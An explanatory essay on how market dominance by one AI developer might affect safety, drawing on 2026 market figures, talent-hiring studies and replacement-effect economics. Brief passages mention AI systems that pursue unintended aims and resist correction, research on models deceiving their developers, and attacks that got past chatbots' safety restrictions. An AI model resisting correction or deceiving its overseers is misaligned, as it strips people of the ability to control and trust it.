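# Does market dominance by one AI developer help or hinder safety?

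## The two-sided argument and its terms

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and compete for customers, researchers and computing power. Economists, lawyers and AI safety researchers disagree about what would happen to safety if one of these companies became a *dominant developer*, meaning one with a lead in sales or capability so large that rivals barely constrain its choices.

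Hopes and fears about a dominant developer both start with its profits. A company without serious rivals can raise its prices and earn a *monopoly profit*, meaning profit above what it could earn under effective competition. That money pays for the best researchers and covers the sales lost if the firm delays a launch by three months to run more tests. No competitor takes its customers in the meantime. But the profit also gives the firm a reason to protect its existing sales. A new product may take sales from the firm's old one, which economists call *cannibalization*, and if the old product is lucrative enough, the firm may release the new one late or never.

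Each step could help or harm safety. The researchers may make models more reliable or only more powerful. The firm may spend its spare months on testing, or it may put the model straight into *internal use*, meaning use in the company's own work, whether or not the public has access. Late release is the hardest step to judge. A firm may delay a harmless chatbot because it would reduce search advertising revenue, but it may have no sales to protect by delaying a model that is good at breaking into computer networks.

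Spare money makes it easier for a firm to wait for safety tests. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) sketches a case for company boards in which a company has already promised delivery and reserved computing capacity when its safety team asks for more tests. The delay would leave a gap in the quarter's revenue. Sharma advises boards to work out beforehand what a 90-day delay would do to cash and customer obligations. A firm with a large monopoly profit would get through those 90 days comfortably, though its managers might still refuse to wait.

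### Three meanings of safety

People who argue about AI safety often have different harms in mind. *Accidents and loss of control* are unintended harms, such as when a model makes a serious error in a hospital's software, or pursues aims its developers never gave it and resists correction. *Misuse* is when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, such as a cyberattack. *Concentration of power* is when a few people control decisive economic, political or military means.

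Dominance affects each of them differently. With accidents, a developer that has time can test more, but a single supplier's mistakes also spread widely. Vipra and Korinek (2024) point out in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that if search, customer service and manufacturing all rely on one foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other firms adapt to their own tasks), a flaw in that model threatens a large part of the economy at once.

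A market with only one AI developer has fewer points of access to guard against misuse. Competition has pushed some firms that were trying to catch up, including Meta, to publish their models for anyone to download. Vipra and Korinek note that programmers used Meta's published Llama model to devise attacks that got around the safety restrictions of other companies' chatbots. But they also warn that a monopolist can gather resources faster and build more powerful models, with more potential for misuse.

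Concentration of power differs from accidents and misuse because dominance is itself a large part of the harm. A large developer can lobby against rules it dislikes, and Vipra and Korinek expect that risk to grow with the money at stake. So a policy that left only one developer of *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given time, could plausibly reduce accidents and misuse while making concentration of power worse. Anyone who says dominance is "good for safety" has to specify which harm they mean and how they would weigh it against the others.

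### Three motives for withholding

*Withholding* means not releasing a finished or nearly finished product. A firm may withhold a product to protect revenue, as when a search company holds back a chatbot that would answer questions without showing advertisements. It may also withhold to keep an advantage. According to Vipra and Korinek, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google published its AI research less freely and held back critical details of its models, which made it harder for others to catch up. Or a firm may withhold to prevent harm. According to Sharma, Anthropic's stock-market filing provides for a team to examine each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and the company may then delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use.

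A firm's motive for withholding a model affects what it will do next. A firm protecting revenue will probably launch as soon as a rival does, whatever the dangers, because the rival will take that revenue anyway. A firm trying to keep an advantage would use the model heavily in its own work while denying it to outsiders. A firm worried about loss of control ought to limit internal use as well.

Outsiders can seldom tell a firm's motive from its behaviour. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology analyst's newsletter, reports that OpenAI has published a chart on which an unreleased internal model predicts text better than any model the company sells. Any of the three motives could explain that gap, or the product may not be ready. A firm that withholds a model for commercial reasons also has a strong incentive to call its decision a safety measure.

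### Dominance in AI and dominance elsewhere

A firm can dominate AI itself, or it can dominate another market and spend the proceeds on AI. Google is the main example of the second kind. Its annual revenue has passed $400 billion, much of it from advertising, but it receives a small share of what businesses pay for direct access to language models.

The two halves of the argument concern different kinds of dominance. Fear of cannibalization applies best to a firm like Google, which has an old and profitable product that AI could displace. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business of that kind, and their new models mostly displace their own previous ones. The hope that dominance gives a developer time for testing depends on dominance in AI itself. Search profits can pay for a long delay, but they do not stop another AI company from launching first. A firm could therefore have all the money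 that the hopeful half of the argument requires and still face a *race*, a contest in which being first is worth so much that developers give up safety for speed.

### Where the argument comes from

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that large firms with some market power drive technical progress better than the small price-taking firms of textbook competition, because the prospect of temporary monopoly profit makes risky investment worthwhile. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less incentive to innovate than a newcomer, because the new profit would partly replace profit the monopolist already earns. Economists call this the *replacement effect*. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) interpret the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, to mean that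 innovation is highest when firms face enough competition to push them to improve but not so much that they cannot profit.

All of this is about innovation, so it needs care when applied to safety. Schumpeter and Arrow treat a monopolist's slowness as a loss to society, but it may be a gain if it delays the release of a dangerous product.

The claim that monopolists behave better came from the investor Peter Thiel. *Zero to One* (2014), which he wrote with Blake Masters, argues that a firm in fierce competition must think about survival, whereas a monopoly such as Google is free to care about its workers, its products and its effect on the world. This leaves open whether a monopoly will choose to do so. By "monopoly", Thiel meant a firm that does something so well that no other firm offers a close substitute.

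Company law can also provide the same latitude. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation. It must therefore balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI.

### How concentrated frontier AI is in late 2026

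No company fits the definition of a dominant developer at the end of 2026, though two come near it in parts of the market. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a venture-capital firm's market study, puts business spending on deploying AI at $177 billion a year. Drawing on the same study, the journalist 岳 (2026) reports in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together take 69% of that spending, up from 50% a year earlier. In the narrower market for API access, where companies pay to connect their own software to a language model, Anthropic has 55%, up from 40% a year earlier, OpenAI has 31%, and Google has 9%, down from 21%. Menlo surveyed nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies and has invested in Anthropic, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

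OpenAI leads among consumers. The firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT accounted for more than 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). Three months earlier, Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) had put its share under half on a different measure. Many claims about dominance in this industry depend on which measure is used.

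Anthropic and OpenAI are close in total revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) cites a regulatory filing that puts Anthropic's run rate, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, at about $81 billion. Parekh puts OpenAI on course for about $70 billion and finds the companies' best public models level on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the two companies' combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The 89% share in The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* covers only start-ups, so it leaves out Google.

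Anthropic's high revenue has not yet turned into monopoly profit. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in that amount in the first half of 2026 and made an operating loss of $693 million. Excluding stock-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts, it made a margin of about 10%. Nearly half its revenue passes through cloud marketplaces owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which compete with it. Anthropic would rely mostly on investors' money to get through a delay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion still in hand. Even so, Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. This is some evidence that cash without dominance does not make a developer much more willing to wait.

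### Whether AI tends towards monopoly

The effect of dominance on safety is an urgent practical question if the market is heading for a single winner anyway. Otherwise, a dominant developer may appear only briefly or only through deliberate policy.

Economists call a market a *natural monopoly* when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two could. Formally, the cost function *C* is subadditive: *C*(Q₁ + Q₂) < *C*(Q₁) + *C*(Q₂) for any way of dividing the output. Suppose that training a model costs a fixed amount F and each answer costs c. One firm that supplies Q answers spends F + cQ. Two firms that share the market spend 2F + cQ between them, so society pays for the training twice.

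Vipra and Korinek think that the frontier AI market tends toward concentration in a few firms. Training cost roughly $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $630 million for Google's Gemini, and spending on computing power for frontier training had been roughly tripling each year. Each answer costs little by comparison. One model can also edit text, plan a holiday and check computer code, so the developer spreads the training cost over many industries. The leaders have already secured scarce chips and data, and customers find it costly to switch. Vipra and Korinek expected two tiers, with a few well-funded firms holding some market power at the frontier and a crowded market behind them. They granted that in early 2024 OpenAI and Google were charging barely enough to cover the cost of running their models.

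Goldstein and Salib accept that training a model is expensive and each answer is cheap, but reply that the outcome depends on how large F is relative to the market. Their rough figures are $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to run it and more than $10 billion in revenue. On those numbers, a second firm raises the industry's total cost from $6 billion to $7 billion. If the two firms split the customers evenly, each spends $3.5 billion and takes in over $5 billion, so both survive.

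Goldstein and Salib add that imitation is cheap. The cost of training a model to a given level halves about every eight months, so after two years a follower pays an eighth of what the pioneer paid. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained a model better than GPT-4 for a little over $5 million, although that sum excludes the research behind it. They also don't expect a large user base to lock in a lead, as it does in social media. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania had argued that more users bring more data and hence better models. Goldstein and Salib answer that developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, for which user data hardly matters. As a historical example, they cite Google, which had the money, the computers and the key invention behind today's language models in 2017 but lost its lead to two newcomers.

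The market figures for 2026 partly support each side. According to Vipra and Korinek, OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI in 2023, including Microsoft's products built on them, and Anthropic was too small to list separately. In 2026, Anthropic leads in sales to businesses. Such a large shift in three years is hard to reconcile with a natural monopoly.

But the followers have not competed away the leaders' revenue. 岳 reports that between September 2025 and September 2026, freely downloadable models rose from 11% to 19% of the text American businesses processed with AI, while their share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4%. The downloadable models cost about $0.13 per million tokens (the word fragments developers bill by), compared with $0.70 for closed models. Customers will evidently pay five times as much for frontier models, which looks like the two tiers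 Vipra and Korinek predicted.

Goldstein and Salib's comfortable ratio of $1 billion to more than $10 billion also no longer describes the leading firms' finances. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against revenue that Mowshowitz gives as $16.8 billion. This spending does not refute Goldstein and Salib, because some of that computing serves customers and would grow with sales anyway.

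The answer depends on whether a *lead*, the distance in time or capability between the first developer and the second, shrinks or grows by itself. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for computing power, and computing power yields better AI. Cheap imitation has so far kept that loop from producing one winner. Vipra and Korinek allow that imitation might not be enough if a model could improve itself without human help. Its owner might then draw further ahead each month and end as a large monopoly. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to build AI that improves itself in this way, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

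## How large profits attract researchers, and what the researchers then do

Revenue pays for researchers as well as computing power, and one good researcher can be worth an enormous salary. 宁明亮 (2026), in *AI人才天价薪酬背后*, reports that Chinese recruiters justify such salaries on the grounds that training a frontier model is so expensive that a better method may save many millions of dollars. The saving grows with the size of the firm. A researcher who cut Anthropic's estimated quarterly computing bill of nearly $10 billion by 1% would save the company almost $100 million in three months. At a firm a tenth of the size, the same idea would save almost $10 million. The largest developer can therefore outbid its rivals for the same researcher and still gain from the hire.

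### Pay, computing power and colleagues

Pay at the leading developers has risen quickly. OpenAI's British company had an average of 110 staff in 2025, who cost about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). The figure for the year before was £1.1 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), which summarises a Guardian story. The average includes people in sales and government relations, and the researchers earn the most. At the extreme, Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (*Why sky high pay for AI researchers is bad for the future*, an essay in *Nature*).

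OpenAI's British staff received about two-thirds of their pay in shares. Both the staff and the investors who set the share price were betting on the company's future value. A developer can therefore make such offers without a monopoly profit if investors expect large profits later. This weakens the claim that a company has to dominate its market before it can hire the best people.

Universities cannot match these offers. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by linking their publications to US Census employment records. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article about the exodus on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that annual pay for the best-paid 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. About 70% of those who moved to companies were still there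 five years later. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) finds a similar shift among 150,000 computer scientists between 2005 and 2020. Publishing at an AI conference predicted a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to a university post.

Computing power may attract researchers even more than pay does. A professor who wants to study a large model has to win a grant, buy equipment, hire engineers and then wait for time on a shared computer. At a frontier developer, the same person can start at once. Berkeley professor Joey Gonzalez told The Information that it would be very hard to give up such resources and go back to working with poorly equipped students (张, *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*). Gonzalez expects most colleagues now on leave at AI companies to stay there. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business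 school, worries about losing faculty to the companies' computing power and data, and to the wealth that a stock-market listing could bring (The News International, *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, 2026).

Researchers also follow one another. In June 2026, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Two AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, then joined him, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). Each arrival makes the firm more attractive to researchers who want to work with the people there, so a small advantage in talent can grow without a further rise in pay.

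The public loses some knowledge when researchers move to industry. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a summary of a study by Akcigit and colleagues, reports that researchers who move permanently publish 65% fewer papers a year and file 530% more patents. Outsiders, including those who work on safety, then have less research to check or build on. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. Recruitment also affects the study of market power. 新智元 lists the economist Anton Korinek, whose paper with Vipra warned about concentration in AI, among Anthropic's recent recruits. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reports that some observers worry that corporate backing distorts how such scholars approach their work.

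### Hiring the staff without buying the company

A rich firm that wants a whole team can buy the start-up that employs it, but competition authorities may object. Founder Collective's *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires*, an investor's guide, describes the usual workaround, in which the large firm pays the start-up a big fee to license its technology and hires its founders and best researchers. The start-up continues to exist without them. Its investors get their return from the fee, while recent employees may get nothing.

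ff.co's *AI Acquihires* reports that Google spent $2.4 billion on a deal of this kind with the coding start-up Windsurf, and that Microsoft spent $650 million on one with Inflection. Google also paid about $2.7 billion in 2024, a fee that covered other people too, to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind today's language models. He had left in 2021 after Google declined to release his chatbot. 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026) reports that Shazeer left again for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after his return.

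### Hiring people to use them or to deny them to rivals

A firm may gain from hiring someone even if it has nothing useful for that person to do. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023) analyses two rivals that could each hire the staff of a start-up in an unrelated market. Suppose the team would cost the first firm $80 million and bring in $50 million, a loss of $30 million. The first firm should still hire the team if the second firm would otherwise do so and take $60 million of the first firm's profit. Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding. It can leave consumers worse off and make the team's jobs less secure. 宁明亮 believes that the largest AI pay offers follow the same logic, with each firm considering how much it would lose if a competitor hired the person.

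Akcigit and Goldschlag (2023), in *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?*, apply a related idea to individual inventors. In their model, an established monopolist earns a profit π. An inventor at a new firm has an idea that would raise that profit by a fraction λ and would cost φ to put into production. The interesting case is

π(1 + λ) > φ > πλ.

The new firm earns nothing yet, so it would gain π(1 + λ) from the idea, which is more than the cost. The monopolist already earns π, so it would gain only πλ, which is less than the cost. This difference is the replacement effect applied to a single hire.

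Suppose π is $100 million, the idea would raise it to $130 million, and production would cost $50 million. The new firm would go ahead, make $80 million and drive the monopolist out. If the monopolist hires the inventor first and shelves the idea, it keeps its $100 million. It can therefore outbid the new firm, which could pay at most $80 million. With equal bargaining power, the model gives a wage of $90 million. Without the monopolist's interest, the inventor would have split the $80 million with the new firm and received $40 million. So the inventor earns more than twice as much, and the public never gets the product.

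The model predicts that inventors hired by established firms will earn more and produce less. To test this, Akcigit and Goldschlag combined US patent records with employment records for about 760,000 inventors between 2000 and 2016. They defined incumbents as firms at least 21 years old with at least 1,000 employees, and young firms as those at most five years old. They matched each inventor who joined a young firm with one who joined an incumbent in the same quarter and sector, was close in age and had a similar record in each of the previous four years. They followed both for four years after the move.

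Inventors who joined incumbents earned 12.6% more than their counterparts at young firms, but they filed about 6% fewer successful patent applications, and each application received about 11% fewer citations. Their patents also cited their own employer's earlier patents more often, which usually indicates smaller improvements to existing work. Promotion to management does not seem to explain their lower output, because inventors at young firms are more likely to be managers. The share of inventors working for incumbents rose from about 49% in 2000 to 57% in 2016.

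Akcigit and Goldschlag acknowledge that these estimates are not causal. In *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms*, Choo (2026) explains that the comparison cannot show that innovation was lost, because inventors choose their employers and there is no record of what the same person would have produced elsewhere. For instance, an inventor with an idea ready to patent may prefer a start-up, and matching on past patents would not account for that. The start-up might also lack the equipment to carry out the same work.

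The size of the estimates also counts against hoarding as the main motive. If incumbents hired inventors mostly to shelve their ideas, output should fall by far more than a tenth. Evidence of hoarding may be easier to find in retention than in recruitment. Choo cites a study by Wu and Qian in which a legal change connected with patent eligibility raised the affected firms' monthly net hiring of researchers by 0.31 percentage points, mostly because fewer people left. But Choo points out that the change may also have made the firms' own projects more profitable, so the researchers they kept were not necessarily idle.

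An AI firm that hoarded researchers would have to pay them not to use its expensive computers while competitors advanced, so hoarding seems unlikely at present, though a dominant developer might find it easier. Keeping researchers who make models more capable mostly idle would slow AI progress, which people worried about accidents might welcome, but doing the same to safety researchers would deprive everyone of the benefits of their work.

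### Whether money is enough

The clearest test of whether large profits attract researchers came in 2025, when Meta used its advertising profits to recruit for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界* (钟, 2026) reports that Meta hired eight researchers from OpenAI in two weeks, and that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, compared the experience to a burglary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received one.

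Meta has attracted many researchers but lost about as many. 宁明亮 cites data showing that 778 research scientists joined the company in a year and 785 left. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch, one of the best-known recruits of 2025, delayed leaving until the company had launched its Muse models and assistant. Meta can still attract prominent researchers. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz joined in August 2026, after leaving OpenAI for the start-up Thinking Machines Lab and returning to OpenAI earlier in the year.

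The money bought Meta a new family of models but has not put it among the three companies that take most of what businesses spend on AI. Google, which has even larger advertising revenue, lost Shazeer and Jumper within three days. The pattern is similar in China, where pay for top specialists has reached about $2.8 million a year. More than 100 senior AI staff still left the biggest internet companies over the past year, nearly 70 of them from one unit at ByteDance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). About 30 of those who left the ByteDance unit went to Tencent, so some of these moves are one wealthy firm outbidding another.

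The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025, before Meta's campaign, that 80% of Anthropic's staff stayed for at least two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. More recently, 宁明亮 put the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at 0.8 years. That short tenure mostly reflects hiring. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% in a year, so even if nobody had left, 60% of them would have been there for less than twelve months.

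Many people attribute Anthropic's record to its mission. 钟 cites another SignalFire figure, that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to move to OpenAI. But Anthropic's shares were also rising quickly, and no one has separated the appeal of the mission from the appeal of the money. 新智元 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned staff that more and more people are joining for the money. If a developer becomes dominant partly because idealists want to work there, its success may attract people who care less about its aims, and those people will have less reason to object when it drops a safety test.

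### Limits on changing employer

A firm that cannot keep researchers with money may use contracts instead. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind bound some of its staff in Britain with non-compete clauses, which bar a departing employee from working for a rival for a set time. The clauses lasted six months for some developers and a year for some senior researchers, on top of notice periods, and DeepMind kept paying them during that time. Google said it used such clauses selectively to protect its legitimate interests. Almost all non-competes are void in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters.

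These rules affect how long a lead lasts. Researchers carry much of a developer's training knowledge in their heads, such as which data to mix, how large to make the model, and which experiments failed. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes how this knowledge spreads through the Chinese industry when people change jobs, and sometimes earlier, when candidates explain their team's methods in interviews. As a result, no company there stays ahead for long.

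A year's paid leave makes a departing researcher's knowledge much less useful to a rival, so it could give the first developer more time for testing. It also makes resignation a weaker threat, because the employer knows that a researcher who leaves must give up a year of work at the frontier. Without such a clause, a researcher at OpenAI in California who thinks the company is careless can leave and start at Anthropic within days.

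### How Google's hold on talent produced OpenAI

By 2015, Google had bought DeepMind and employed many of the world's leading AI researchers. Emails disclosed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman show that this worried OpenAI's founders. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested a non-profit that would hold the technology for the world but pay its researchers like the staff of a successful start-up.

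Google tried to keep its researchers. On the day OpenAI was announced in December 2015, Altman told Musk that Google's DeepMind was about to make everyone at the new organisation huge counter-offers to kill it. Altman proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk argued for still higher offers, saying that OpenAI would either hire the best people in the world or lose badly to DeepMind. The most important recruit, Ilya Sutskever, left Google for OpenAI and later told The New York Times that he had turned down offers worth several times what OpenAI paid him.

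Musk and Altman had an interest in looking public-spirited in these emails, and may also have had commercial ambitions. But they wrote them years before the lawsuit, and expressed worry about Google throughout. Google's concentration of talent thus helped to create the company that later overtook it. Choo describes a milder version of this process, citing a study by Babina and Howell which found that research at large companies gives employees ideas and skills that they later take into new ventures. Similarly, a group of OpenAI's researchers left to found Anthropic in 2021.

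A dominant developer would be harder to challenge this way in 2026, because a new company needs billions of dollars for computing before it has anything to sell, and rivals can hire away its founders in the meantime. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI leaders founded, lost four co-founders in a year. 新智元 writes that one of them, Lilian Weng, resigned citing exhaustion and was reported two days later to be joining OpenAI.

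### How many of the researchers work on safety

AI companies do not publish comparable counts of their safety staff, and "safety" covers very different jobs. Stopping a chatbot from inventing legal cases makes it safer and easier to sell, so a firm will pay for that work whatever its managers think about safety. Research into whether a future model might deceive its developers brings in little revenue, so it depends much more on what managers want.

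OpenAI's history shows how quickly an AI developer can change its mind about safety research. In July 2023, the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, complained that safety had taken second place to products, and he moved to Anthropic. In August 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that the staff working on the long-term risks of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI was growing fast throughout this period.

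Safety teams still recruit very able people. Jacob Tsimerman announced a move to OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the most prestigious prize in mathematics, as Tiku reports. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined DeepMind because frontier safety research needed data, computing power and a budget that a university could not supply, according to 爱范儿. This is the best evidence for the view that large profits help safety, since some safety work can only be done at a firm rich enough to run the largest models.

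But the firm also decides whether the work continues. In late June 2026, Meta hired the founders of the safety start-up Virtue AI, including the professors Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, and some of their staff. It let the recruits go about three months later, according to 전 (2026), in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*. A spokesman blamed a clash of working styles and said that Meta's safety research would continue. Meta told Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, that the arrangement had not "worked out as planned". Virtue AI, which had previously worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic, had lost its founders to a single employer that did not keep them.

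### One large safety team or several independent ones

One argument for a single team is that few people can do safety research well, so it is wasteful for three companies to each build the same tool for examining a model's reasoning. A dominant developer could put all these people in one place, give them its most capable model months before release, and let them share results that rival companies would keep from each other. The team would also be studying the model that matters most, because no other developer's model would be nearly as capable.

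Several teams are better than one large team only if their methods differ, so that they make different mistakes. Suppose that one large team has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and that splitting it in two leaves each half with a 40% chance. If the halves work independently on the same model, both miss the flaw only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If they use the same methods and share the same blind spots, both may miss it up to 40% of the time, which is worse than the single team.

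Rival safety teams can check each other's work only if they study the same model, and each team normally studies its own company's. OpenAI and Anthropic made an exception in 2025, when each ran its safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Outside access could also give a dominant developer's model a second examination, but the examiners would need skilled researchers and computing power that the developer had not already hired or bought.

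Having separate employers protects researchers as well as results. When OpenAI dissolved its team, Leike could continue the same research at Anthropic with a frontier model to work on. If one company employed nearly everyone in the field, one manager could end a line of safety research, and researchers who disagreed would have nowhere comparable to go.

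## Why a dominant firm may hold back a new product

A firm that has hired the best researchers may still choose not to sell what they build. If it already earns a large profit, it may lose more from a new product than it gains. Economists have shown that a monopolist can have either less or more reason than a newcomer to launch a product, depending on what they assume about whether anyone else could launch it first.

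### The replacement effect

A hypothetical firm earns 100 from its existing product. Launching a new product would cost 30, and the firm would then earn 120 instead of 100. If no rival could offer anything similar, the firm would end up with 90 if it launched and 100 if it did nothing, so it withholds the product. A newcomer with the same launch cost and potential earnings has no existing profit to lose, so it would gain 90 by launching and would do so at once.

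In general, suppose the old product earns P, the new one earns P′ and launching costs K. Then

monopolist's gain = P′ − P − K

newcomer's gain = P′ − K.

The gap is P, the profit the monopolist already has. Shapiro's *Competition and Innovation* (2012) credits the economist Jean Tirole with naming this the replacement effect.

Kenneth Arrow's 1962 proof concerned a cheaper way of making an existing product. He assumed that the inventor could keep others from using the new method, and that nobody could enter the monopolist's market. If the saving is large enough, a newcomer can charge the full monopoly price and still undercut anyone using the old method, so it earns the full monopoly profit from the new method, P′. If the saving is smaller, competition from the old method holds down the newcomer's price, and it earns less than P′.

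Arrow showed that a monopolist gains less from a cost-saving invention than an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. A saving on each unit is worth more when it applies to more units, and a monopolist sells fewer units because it keeps the price high. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units at price p, and an invention cuts the cost of a unit from 60 to 40. A monopolist's profit would rise from 400 to 900, a gain of 500. A competitive industry would be selling 40 units at a price of 60, and an inventor who charged it 20 a unit for the new method would earn 800.

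Gilbert (2006) points out in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this research, that the proof does not carry over directly to new products. A monopolist can sell the old product alongside the new one and charge more to the customers who want the new one most, while a newcomer has only the new one to sell. In a model by Greenstein and Ramey that Gilbert cites, this makes the new product worth more to the monopolist than to the newcomer. The replacement effect is most reliable when the new product makes the old one obsolete.

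### When a rival could launch first

Arrow's monopolist faced no threat of entry. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked what would happen if a newcomer could patent the new technology first. In the invented example, suppose that a rival's launch would leave the firm with 40 and earn the rival 60, minus the same launch cost of 30. If the firm can keep the rival out by launching first, doing so leaves it with 90 instead of 40, so it launches the product it would otherwise have withheld.

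The firm also has more at stake than its rival. Getting there first is worth 50 to the firm (90 − 40) and only 30 to the rival (60 − 30), so the firm would outbid the rival for a patent that decided the matter. Leaving out the launch cost, which is the same for both, write M for the monopoly profit with the new technology, D for what the old firm earns beside a rival, and E for what the rival earns. The monopolist bids more whenever

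M − D > E, or M > D + E.

This usually holds because two competitors force each other's prices down and together earn less than one monopolist would. It fails if the new technology is so good that the old firm could not compete with it at all. Then D is zero, E equals M, and both firms would bid the same amount.

Even a small chance that a rival will launch can lead the firm to launch first. If the firm waits and the rival launches with probability p, the firm's expected payoff is 100 − 60p. Launching first gives it 90, which is better when p is above one in six. That threshold depends on the invented numbers, but the calculation shows why a firm that looks secure may still release a product it would prefer to hold back.

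Gilbert lists the demanding assumptions behind the 1982 result. The highest spender must be almost certain to win the patent, the patent must block every other way into the market, and the monopolist must face no competition in the old technology. The newcomer must also be unable to make a deal with the monopolist afterwards. Salant (1982) dropped the last assumption in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*. If firms can sell their patents, the more efficient inventor always wins the race, and one firm then buys the other's rights. A single firm still ends up making the product, but it is as likely to be the newcomer as the old monopolist.

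### When research may fail

Gilbert and Newbery treated research as an auction. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) instead assumed that research spending raises the chance of a discovery without guaranteeing one, and concluded that the monopolist invests less than its challenger.

The reasoning is clearest when the discovery would make the old technology worthless. Let V be the value of making the discovery, and let W₁ and W₂ be the values of the monopolist's and the challenger's positions while the search continues. A firm that succeeds gives up its position in exchange for V, so the monopolist would gain V − W₁ from success and the challenger would gain V − W₂. W₁ is larger than W₂ because the monopolist collects its old profit until someone succeeds. The monopolist therefore gains less from speeding up the search.

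A monopolist may again try to pre-empt a challenger if the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one. Gilbert reports that in plausible numerical examples of this case, the monopolist invests at more than twice the challenger's rate. In some models, a firm with a large enough lead in experience can make its rivals give up, after which it has no need to hurry. In simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski, however, leaders often ease off and rely on what they already know, while followers work harder and catch up.

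Which theory fits an AI developer depends on the decision it faces. A company with a finished model knows it can release it, so the pre-emption theory fits better, provided that the release would keep a rival out. A company deciding how much to spend on a new line of research is closer to Reinganum's monopolist. If no rival is close, Arrow's argument applies to both decisions.

### Buying the rival's project

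Now suppose launching first would not keep the rival out. The firm would then launch only if adding the new product raised its profit from 40 to more than 70, enough to cover the cost of 30. It may do better to buy the rival's project. Keeping its monopoly is worth 60 to the firm (100 − 40), while the project is worth only 30 to the rival. At a price of 45, the firm keeps 55 instead of 40, and the rival's owners receive 45 instead of 30. The firm then shelves the project, because its monopoly is secure again and launching would cut its income from 100 to 90.

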